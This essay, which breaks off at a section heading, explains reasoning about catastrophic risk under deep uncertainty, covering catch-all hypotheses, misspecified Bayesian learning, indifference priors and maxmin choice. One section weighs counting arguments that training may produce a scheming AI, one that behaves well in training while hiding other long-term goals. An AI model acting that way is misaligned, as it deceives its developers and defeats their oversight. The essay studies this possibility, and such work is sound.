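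Even if survival counts fully as evidence of safety, it provides little reassurance about recent technologies. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty years after 1945. If we treat those years as independent trials with a constant risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk is nearly 4% a year, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within two decades.

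## How should beliefs change when the true explanation may not be on the list?

A test can favour one explanation over another only if someone has thought of both. Nobody at Los Alamos had thought of the lithium-7 reaction before Castle Bravo, so no measurement could have raised its probability. Bayes' rule has the same limitation, because it only redistributes probability among the hypotheses on a list. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and partly reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2017). He argued that the probabilities of hypotheses can add up to 1 only if the list includes every possible explanation of the data, and he didn't think anyone could write such a list.

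The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016, *New Theory about Old Evidence*). He advised against giving the catch-all a numerical prior. People normally choose a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, but the catch-all has no content to compare. For the same reason, nobody can calculate how probable it makes a particular observation.

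### One odd reading

Suppose an engineer gives a 90% probability to a model on which her machine is safe, 5% to a model on which it is dangerous, and 5% to the possibility that neither is true. She then sees an odd temperature reading that had a probability of 0.001 under the safe model and 0.01 under the dangerous one. Her new beliefs also depend on how probable she thinks the reading was if neither model is true.

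| Probability of the reading under the catch-all | Safe model | Dangerous model | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1% | 7.8% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 47.4% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| 0.001 | 62.1% | 34.5% | 3.4% |

In the top row, the catch-all contributes 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the probability of the reading, while the safe model contributes 0.0009 and the dangerous one 0.0005. The catch-all therefore rises from 5% to 78%. In the bottom row it falls to about 3%, because the reading was no more probable under the catch-all than under the safe model. In every row, the odds of the safe model against the dangerous one fall from 18:1 to 1.8:1. She would have this evidence of danger even without the catch-all.

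To get an overall risk, she also needs a fallback probability, which is the chance of disaster if neither model is true. Suppose the dangerous model makes disaster certain and the safe one rules it out. In the top row, a fallback of 10% gives an overall risk of about 16%, and a fallback of 90% gives 78%. In the bottom row, the same fallbacks give 35% and 38%. So with the 10% fallback, doubting her list lowers the overall risk she infers from the same reading. A surprise is a reason to think that an explanation is missing from the list, but it doesn't show whether that explanation would make disaster likely.

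Leaving out explanations because they seem improbable can also cause errors, as Fitelson and Thomason (2008) warn in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*. Suppose the only alternatives to the safe model are the dangerous model, with a probability of 5%, and an exotic fault, with a probability of 0.1%, that would be certain to produce the reading. Omitting the fault lowers the probability that the safe model is false only from 5.1% to 5%, but it lowers the probability of the reading, given that the safe model is false, from about 2.9% to 1%.

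Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example in which the missing explanation is reassuring. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five dishes test positive. If she began with even odds, the odds that the kitchen is careless are now more than three million to one. But even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 inspections, so she starts to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. Even if she had given contamination only a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, its probability is now about 86%. If the strips are contaminated, the tests provide no evidence against the kitchen.

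Before she thinks of the strips, the inspector can compare the probabilities of the two kitchens but can't calculate either one. The comparison works because the catch-all's unknown numbers cancel out of the ratio. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit and treat her probabilities as conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she is considering. That may be enough for comparing scientific theories, but someone deciding whether to start a dangerous process needs an unconditional probability, and so has to give the catch-all at least a rough probability.

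Reserving some probability for a catch-all, which covers theories nobody has thought of yet, creates a difficulty that the philosopher John Earman noticed. Each new theory has to take its prior from the catch-all, a process he called "shaving off". If the catch-all starts at 5% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory starts at about 1 in 20,000. It would need very strong evidence to catch up, just because nobody thought of it sooner. We can avoid this by reconsidering all our priors when a new theory appears, but then the catch-all was never a fixed reserve of probability.

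### Is something usually missing?

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that the list of explanations usually leaves some good ones out. His case, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, is that scientists have repeatedly been able to think of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well, and later scientists have found radically different theories that the same evidence supported just as well. For example, the evidence that persuaded people of Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, Newton's and today's mechanics, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford infers that our best current theories probably have "unconceived alternatives" too.

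The philosopher Philip Kitcher holds that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to doubt a theory until someone produces that rival. Stanford answers that the historical record makes the rival's existence probable. Critics have questioned this induction, and Stanford concedes that the historical evidence is fallible.

For decisions about risk, whether a theory's predictions hold matters more than whether the theory is true. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although physicists have replaced it, because the errors are negligible at the speeds and masses involved. Lord Kelvin's model of a cooling Earth, by contrast, gave an age that was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. Newton's theory fails in conditions far from those in which people first tested it, and a new process may likewise operate far from the conditions in which people have tested their theories.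 Stanford's argument is therefore a reason to give the catch-all more weight when a process is unlike anything tried before, though it can't show whether the missing explanation would be dangerous.

A record of past omissions could be used to set the catch-all's probability. According to Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin base this probability on how often the agent has been unaware of something in the past. Four of the forty models in the engineer's laboratory had left out something important, so Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance (5/42) of an omission in the next one. Three of the four omissions were bad news, so the same rule gives a 67% chance (4/6) that another would be too. The second figure rests on only four cases, but it is some evidence about whether an omission would be good or bad news.

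Steele and Stefánsson doubt that catch-alls make sense. To define "everything else", an agent would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those that, by assumption, she can't describe. They admit that this objection may prove too much, since people have beliefs about many things they can't define precisely. Still, they see no proof that rationality requires a catch-all. In practice, an engineer who knows her laboratory's record can reasonably expect her next model to omit something, even if she can't say what.

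### Learning from a list that lacks the truth

An agent who ignores all this and applies Bayes' rule to an incomplete list may still become very confident. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under certain conditions, her beliefs concentrate on whichever listed models are nearest to the truth. Statisticians measure nearness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the model's, the divergence is

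D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

added up over all outcomes. The model with the smallest D is the one that gives the data the highest probability in the long run.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 75%. The 50% hypothesis is closer to the truth, with a divergence of about 0.020 compared with 0.054 for the other. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours the fair coin by 30 to 1. After 600 heads in 1,000, the ratio is more than 500 trillion to 1. The agent is then practically certain that the coin is fair, which is false, although in this case her predictions are only moderately wrong.

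Kullback–Leibler divergence does not account for how much harm a model's errors could do. Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on each run, and a dial that harmlessly reads high half the time. Model A has the right failure rate but puts the chance of a high reading at 55%. Model B has the right chance for the dial but puts the chance of failure at 1 in a billion. A's divergence is about 0.005 and B's is about 0.001, so the agent's beliefs settle on B, even though it understates the chance of failure 100,000-fold. In 10,000 runs she would expect one failure, which favours A by 100,000 to 1, but the dial readings would favour B by more than 10²¹ to 1.

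Even this limited form of convergence can fail. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this with a simple curve-fitting problem. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they choose x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus random noise. On tails, they set both to exactly zero. The best curve is a flat line. A Bayesian then compares the flat line with more complicated curves, falsely assuming that the noise is the same everywhere.

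With 100 data points, the Bayesian fits a wiggly curve that predicts badly, even though the flat line was on the list with a substantial prior. In other versions of the problem, more data led to more and more complicated curves. The points at exactly zero cause the problem. No single curve with constant noise can match data that are exact in one place and scattered elsewhere, but a mixture of curves that nearly meet there can come closer. The mixture gains probability even though the individual curves are poor.

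Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new belief ∝ prior × likelihood^η

When η is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and when η is 0, the evidence has no effect. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η by checking how well different values would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. In the curve-fitting problem, this gave an η of about 0.4, so evidence that would normally count as 100 to 1 counted as only about 6 to 1. The method did far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the assumption about noise was false, and hardly worse when it was true.

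It is still unclear how often real data cause this problem. The remedy also requires a series of past predictions to check, which an engineer doesn't have before the first run of a new process. Slower learning weakens alarming and reassuring evidence alike, so it reduces overconfidence without favoring pessimistic conclusions.

### When someone thinks of a new explanation

Bayes' rule covers learning that a listed possibility is true or false, but not thinking of a new one, which philosophers call awareness growth. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. Under it, the agent keeps the ratios between her old probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives 95% to the safe model and 5% to the dangerous one, and then thinks of a third. If she gives the new model 20%, the others shrink to 76% and 4%, and their ratio stays at 19 to 1.

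The rule doesn't determine whether the new model should get 20% or 2%. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the range. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the original theory to allow for discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new idea can rationally change the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who had said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to their just being warm friends. Both possibilities were on your list from the start, but the new idea changed their ratio because it gave an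 innocent explanation of the evidence.

A new distinction can have the same effect as a new explanation. When the engineer realises that her seal might behave differently in the cold, and that the machine will stand outdoors, a leak becomes more probable.

Defenders of the rule can split such cases into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then changes the ratios as she works out what the possibility implies. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps to justify changing the ratios. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) also separates two stages, but argues that a theory must first explain how the set of possibilities changes before it can say what probabilities to assign. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with even a slight doubt about her prior may appear to break the rule, because the new possibility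 can lead her to switch to a different prior.

Reverse Bayesianism therefore works best as a default for new ideas that don't affect the comparison between the old explanations. A new idea about a dangerous process will often affect it. The idea may reveal a new way for the process to fail, but it may also explain away a warning sign, as the surprise party and the contaminated strips did.

### Bad news that you expect should already count

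Although an agent can't know what she will learn, her present estimate limits what she can coherently expect to believe later. If E is something she may observe, then

P(X) = P(E) × P(X | E) + P(not E) × P(X | not E)

Her estimate today is the average of her possible estimates tomorrow, weighted by how probable each one is. This is called conservation of expected evidence, so she can't coherently expect new evidence to make her more pessimistic on average. If she does expect that, her present estimate is too low.

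The rule also applies when bad surprises are more likely than good ones. Suppose someone puts the risk of disaster at 10%. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a bad surprise, which would raise her estimate to 25%, and a 10% chance of a good one, which would lower it to 5%. In the remaining 60% of cases there is no surprise, and she expects to stay at 10%. The average of these future estimates is 14%, so she should move to 14% now. She could instead keep her estimate of 10%, but only if a period without surprises would lower it to about 3.3%. Once she has made either correction, the expectation of bad surprises gives her no further reason for pessimism.

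Joe Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own forecast. In 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such AI were built. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks he had accepted the argument in the abstract without it seeming real, as a young man may know that war is horrible and still be shocked by it.

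Expected feelings don't always deserve this weight. As Carlsmith points out, someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. She should adopt her expected future beliefs now only if she trusts them more than her present ones. Carlsmith usually trusts his future beliefs more, because he will have more evidence by then.

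The rule also limits large changes. The chance that an estimate will rise to at least x times its present value can't exceed 1/x, because otherwise the average of the future estimates would be higher than the present one. Someone who puts the risk at 1% must therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever put it at 10%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster must think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever drop to 99%, since that would multiply her probability of avoiding disaster by 100.

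These limits are less secure when an agent expects to think of new possibilities, since Bayes' rule doesn't describe how her beliefs change when she does. But if new ideas about similar processes have usually raised her estimates, she can treat that record as evidence and raise her estimate now, without knowing what the next idea will be.

### Estimates that usually move one way

Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average change in a coherent agent's estimate be zero, so she may still be able to predict which way it will probably move. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster in the next ten years, with one percentage point for each year. After five quiet years, 5 points of risk remain out of 95, so her estimate is 5.3%. In the sixth year, there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen and her estimate will fall to 4.3%, and a 1% chance that it will jump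 to 100%. The likely small decrease and the unlikely large increase balance exactly. Counting good and bad surprises would not show this balance, because it ignores their size.

Estimates can also rise predictably without implying that disaster is likely. Carlsmith gives an example he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which people on a river boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. Any waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death starts at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile.

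| What happens | Probability | Estimated risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 20% | 8%, then 0% |
| No sign, small waterfall | 72% | 8%, then 10%, then 0% |
| No sign, big waterfall | 8% | 8%, then 10%, then 100% |

The people in the boat will probably become more worried after a mile, and will then probably survive. Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI follow this pattern. If a person expects very capable AI to arrive, sees a small risk if it does, and has no good way to rule out that risk beforehand, she should expect to grow more worried as the technology approaches. But the people in the boat raise their estimate of the risk only from 8% to 10% when they see no sign. Seeing no sign couldn't justify a jump to 50%, since they had thought it 80% likely that they would see none.

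Repeated swings are another warning sign. Someone at 20% should see at most a 2/3 chance of moving to 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of moving back to 20%. The chance of going up and back ten times is below 0.5%, so anyone who expects to do so is probably not responding to evidence. Carlsmith admits that his own worry varies from day to day. This may be because people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at a time. If so, an average over many days may be a better estimate than today's figure.

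If someone has moved from a tiny probability to 20% without seeing anything very surprising, at least one of the two estimates was a mistake, and it may well have been the first. Carlsmith advises admitting the error rather than keeping the new estimate low to stay consistent with the old one.

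## Does ignorance by itself favour disaster or safety?

An agent who follows every rule for revising beliefs still needs initial probabilities. If she knows almost nothing about a process, one old suggestion is the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility the same probability unless she has a reason to favour some of them. This gives the right answer for dice, but when people apply similar reasoning to advanced AI, some conclude that disaster is nearly certain and others that it is very unlikely.

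### How the answer depends on the list

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used an imaginary cube factory to show what can go wrong. Suppose you know only that the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and you want the probability that the next cube's side will be at most half a metre. You could spread your probability evenly over the possible side lengths. But you could just as well spread it evenly over the possible face areas, up to 1 square metre, or the possible volumes, up to 1 cubic metre.

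| What you spread evenly | A half-metre cube's value | Chance of a cube that small or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 0.5 m | 1/2 |
| Area of face | 0.25 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0.125 m³ | 1/8 |

Ignorance gives you no reason to prefer one row, but knowing how the factory works would. If a worker picks each side length by spinning a dial, the answer is 1/2, and if a machine pours out a random amount of metal for each cube, it is 1/8. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed repairing the principle along these lines, by applying it only to the variable that explains the others. This is sensible, but you can use it only if you already know something about the mechanism.

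With a dangerous process, the answers are even further apart. Treating "disaster" and "no disaster" as equally likely gives a 50% chance of disaster. Listing a hundred equally likely outcomes, only one of them a disaster, gives 1%. One participant in a debate about AI risk argued that because most arrangements of atoms are not humans, someone with no idea how the atoms will end up should think doom very likely. But the same argument implies that there will almost certainly be no people on Earth tomorrow. People survive from one day to the next because physical processes don't arrange atoms at random.

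### Radical uncertainty and the alien starship

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a reassuring conclusion from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-term effects either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as unlikely, and concluded that we should "take the plunge".

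Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that it is a fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. We could list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or religious converts, and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is only 1%. Listing another hundred would halve that chance. This reasoning assumes, without support, that every item on the list is equally probable.

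Cowen's defenders could appeal to a historical record instead. Alexander supposes that there have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone. Laplace's rule would give the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species replaced its human-like ancestor, and the same rule gives a 13 in 14 chance, or 93%, that the next such species would do the same. The successors may not have caused all those extinctions, and few of the hundred inventions resemble a machine that can outthink its makers. Anyone choosing between the two records has to argue that one is more like the case at hand.

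*Red teaming existential risk from AI* proposes that estimates of existential risk from technology should start from zero, because the base rate of human extinction is zero. Taken literally, this would make learning impossible, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, and a prior of exactly zero stays at zero however strong the evidence is.

Alexander's own default is that a statement we are totally uncertain about should get a probability of 50%. This can't be a general rule, because extinction, permanent dictatorship and lasting prosperity exclude one another and so can't each have a probability of 50%. But he doesn't rely on this default for AI. He put the risk of extinction at 33%, and said that anyone with a figure other than 50% has to present a specific case for it.

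Two of Cowen's other arguments are better because they don't depend on ignorance. He thinks destruction is easier to describe than the complicated ways a society holds together, so people grow more pessimistic the longer they think about the future. A record of past warnings could support the claim that first-order models err towards pessimism, but Cowen doesn't provide one. He also argues that the relative stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so giving up AI would not preserve it. To weigh that argument, we would have to know something about the dangers of going ahead with AI and of giving it up.

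One commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that radical uncertainty about safety should temper both optimism and pessimism, which is consistent with the formula for flawed arguments.

### What happens by default?

The AI researcher Lauro Langosco thinks that whether doubt should worry us depends on what happens by default. In a default-success scenario, such as experienced engineers building a bridge, things go well unless something in particular goes wrong. In a default-failure scenario, things go badly unless people get particular things right. His examples of default failure are first attempts, such as test launches of new rockets, and contests with a capable opponent, as in computer security. He thinks advanced AI is both a first attempt and a contest of this kind.

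Langosco describes an argument between Alice, who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and Bob, who calls her overconfident because new technologies are hard to predict. Langosco thinks they may be equally uncertain about the future and disagree only about the default outcome. Bob should therefore offer specific reasons for hope instead of appealing to uncertainty in general.

Suppose a stranger has set ten switches on a machine at random. One kind of machine explodes at only one of the 1,024 possible settings, and another kind explodes at all but one. Someone who doesn't know how the switches are set should put the chance of an explosion at about 0.1% for the first kind and 99.9% for the second. If she doesn't know which kind she has and thinks both are equally likely, she should put the chance at 50%. She knows equally little about the switches in all three cases, so the probabilities differ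 only because of what she believes about how the machine is wired.

Some of Langosco's readers objected that nobody can know the default outcome without a model, and that Bob's real doubt is whether past accidents are a fair comparison for AI. This objection is right, and the person who replied to it conceded that the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic. The comparison with rockets doesn't support near-certain failure either, since about half of new rocket families reached orbit on their first attempt. Langosco didn't put the risk from AI above 90%, and he accepts that doubt about a model that predicts disaster with 99% probability is usually a reason to lower that estimate.

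Ignorance therefore favours neither disaster nor safety until someone adds a claim about the mechanism or picks a reference class. Alice and Bob disagree about which claim to add, and they can make progress only by arguing about that choice.

### Counting an AI's possible goals

Some pessimists do make a claim about the mechanism, based on counting the goals it could produce. Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming considers whether an AI might behave well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In the strict version of his counting argument, a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, though he admits it is "not especially principled".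 In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers, and nearly all the ways of answering them that fit the 992 examples are wrong almost everywhere else. Counting these ways would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but it learned to add.

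Bad solutions also lie close to the good ones that ordinary training produces. Other researchers found this by deliberately training networks to get the training examples right and everything else wrong. In one case, the bad networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, while the ordinary network scored 98.5%. Ordinary training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples.

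Defenders of the argument reply that people should count settings of the network's weights instead of possible sets of answers. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so this count correctly predicts that the network learns to add. They think it still predicts trouble with goals, because nothing makes helpfulness the simplest goal. A capable schemer would also give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so good results would not reveal that goal.

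In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader cited an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to find the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this. The experiment gives both sides a little support, because the AI learned the wrong goal at first, but a small change in the examples corrected it, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new examples. However, this AI was far too simple to scheme, so the researchers could tell from its behaviour what it had learned.

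segyges, in *Counting arguments and AI*, compares these counts with a creationist argument about evolution. Creationists calculate the chance that all the information in an organism's genes would appear at once, and leave out the gradual effect of natural selection. Twenty coins show why this matters. If you toss them all together, they will almost never all land heads, but if you keep the heads after each round and toss only the tails again, you will have twenty heads after about six rounds on average.

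Selection works only on what the selector can see, though. If ten of the coins are hidden and you toss each of those once, the chance that they are all heads is 1 in 1,024, however often you re-toss the others. The dispute about scheming is partly over whether an AI's goals are more like the visible coins or the hidden ones. Belrose and Pope think an AI's goals are just a way of describing its behaviour, so training that shapes the behaviour shapes the goals too. Their critics think a capable system could have goals that its behaviour in training doesn't reveal.

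The argument resumed in 2026 with *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to illustrate that "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle, and a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint. Counts of AI goals are incomplete in the same way without an account of how training selects a system.

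A critic replied that the choice of method hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of possible minds. The essayist called this a counting argument about counting arguments and responded with an example from evolution. Only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. We don't yet know how hard it is to build a training process that reliably produces systems that won't kill us.

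In figures he said were only illustrative, the critic put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. He raised it to about 20% for a system that had learned from large amounts of human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Nearly all of his final estimate therefore comes from his beliefs about training rather than from the count. By the end, he and the author both accepted that a count is some evidence, but the author thought it should be given less weight the further it is from how developers actually train AI.

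Belrose and Pope also overreach when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't give a reason to rule it out, and Carlsmith maintains that some of the other arguments don't just restate the counting argument. A figure as low as 0.1% needs positive evidence about training. Belrose and Pope give some, such as the tendency of networks to avoid abrupt changes in behaviour, but only in outline.

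### Estimates that other people need not accept

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, think that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. They say there is no good reference class or well-tested theory to calculate from, so estimates rest only on people's judgement. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Several readers noticed that this treats overestimating the risk differently from underestimating it. If nobody knows the risk, policies should also make sense if it is high.

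A 2026 essay tries to explain why estimates of unprecedented catastrophes differ so much. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific theories would give roughly the same figure after accounting for the available evidence. The risk of a giant asteroid impact is canonical even though nobody has seen one, because astronomers agree about how orbits work and each new observation narrows the estimate. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. If a theory that predicts disaster and one that predicts safety fit the evidence so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and people keep their priors.

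Some evidence may even increase disagreement. If a new AI system finds many security flaws in software, one person may see it as a dangerous attacker and another as a useful defender. The essay also criticises definitions of catastrophe that nobody can check, such as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite record can show that a loss is permanent, and people who substitute different checkable definitions will estimate different things.

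One critic imagined aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor, and who now see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could still use physics to work out what would happen. The critic thought an ideal reasoner could likewise settle the question about AI, using the world's plentiful evidence about computers, economies and politics. The essay's author replied that the aliens agree about the mechanism, and that more data doesn't help if both theories predict it equally well.

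The author's reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the rival theories fit the evidence equally well. Christiano's better forecasting record suggests that some current evidence distinguishes his views from Yudkowsky's, though it hasn't settled how likely a catastrophe is.

The essay recommends that people who disagree about the risk settle in advance on an early sign of danger and on which way it should move their estimates. Suppose one person puts the risk at 80% and another at 5%, and both accept that a certain test result is 20 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. If they see that result, their estimates rise to about 99% and 51%. A second, independent result that is equally strong would put both above 95%.

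### Belief and plausibility

Another response to ignorance is to report it separately from the estimate. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

You know that one of the die's six faces has a star and two are blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, so your Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about the other three faces, and it would close if you saw them.

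A single probability doesn't show this gap. Lohn calculates the probability of an outcome as the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against it. A 25% risk of catastrophe could therefore mean 25% certainty that it will happen and 75% certainty that it won't, or it could mean 0.1% and 0.3%, with ignorance making up the other 99.6%. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

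This could partly explain why, in one study, a group worried about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe at 25% while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. Nobody asked the groups about these separately, so this is only a possibility. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as asking for a probability.

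Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies, but these figures are easy to misread. In the example with 99.6% ignorance, the Plausibility of avoiding catastrophe is 99.9%, slightly higher than the Plausibility of catastrophe. Almost total ignorance makes both outcomes almost completely plausible, so neither figure is a warning or a reassurance on its own.

Combining several opinions with this method also requires assumptions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures. Another rule, which treats disagreement between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an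 important shortcoming, and that people have had less practice estimating Belief and Plausibility than estimating probability.

Neither measure determines what odds you should accept on the die. The probability of a star is 33% if you assume that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen, and 42% if you assume that each hidden face is equally likely to be a star or a blank. Looking at one more face would narrow the gap between Belief and Plausibility from 3/6 to 2/6, whether it showed a star or a blank.

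## How should one choose when no single probability can be trusted?

Someone who has seen only three faces of a die may not know what odds to accept on it, but if she is offered a bet, she has to accept or refuse. She can refuse without expecting to lose. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because a fire would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, someone can adopt a pessimistic policy and refuse to start a dangerous process because a disaster would be terrible, even if she thinks a disaster is unlikely.

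Suppose a machine will gain its owner 10 if it is safe and lose her 100 if it isn't, while leaving it off gains her nothing. She thinks the probability that it is unsafe lies between 1% and 30%, and her best estimate is 5%. If the risk is p, the expected value of running it is

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

At a 5% risk, the expected value is 4.5, so an owner who maximises it runs the machine. She breaks even at a risk of 10/110, or about 9.1%.

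She would leave it off if she thought the risk was above 9.1%. She would also leave it off if she kept her 5% estimate but decided a disaster would mean a loss of more than 190, since 0.05 × 190 equals the 0.95 × 10 she expects to gain. In both cases she would still be following the ordinary rule of expected value. Under several other rules, her estimates and payoffs stay the same, but she responds differently to the range from 1% to 30%.

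### Choosing by the worst model

Under the worst-case rule, or maxmin, she calculates each option's expected value in every model she takes seriously and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Running the machine is worth 8.9 if the risk is 1% and −23 if it is 30%. Leaving it off is worth 0 either way, so she leaves it off.

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from assumptions about preferences. One is that a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of winning a bet on black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the same is true of yellow. But if she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, her probability of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains. Another assumption is that mixing each of two acts with the same sure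 prize, in the same proportions, never changes which act she prefers.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies these and a few more standard assumptions chooses as if they had a set of probability distributions and followed maxmin. This rule fits the common choices at Ellsberg's urn. Someone following maxmin bets on red over black, because the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", where the lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

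Following maxmin is different from believing the worst model. Suppose an investor with no other stake in the machine can pay 15 for a ticket that returns 100 if the machine is unsafe. If she believed the risk was 30%, the ticket would be worth 30 to her and she would buy it. If she follows maxmin, she values the ticket at its worst case, a 1% risk, so it is worth 1 and she declines. The same person would use 30% to decide about the machine and 1% to decide about the ticket, and neither figure is her estimate. An engineer who reports a risk of 30% "to be on the safe side" may therefore mislead people who face a different decision.

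A less extreme rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. If w is the weight on the worst case, running the machine is worth

w × (−23) + (1 − w) × 8.9 = 8.9 − 31.9w

When w is above about 0.28, this is negative and the owner leaves the machine off. In this example, choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single risk between 1% and 30%, and a weight of 0.28 gives the break-even risk of 9.1%. The calculation doesn't use her best estimate of 5%, so her choice would be the same if that estimate rose to 20% and the range didn't change.

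### Weighting the models

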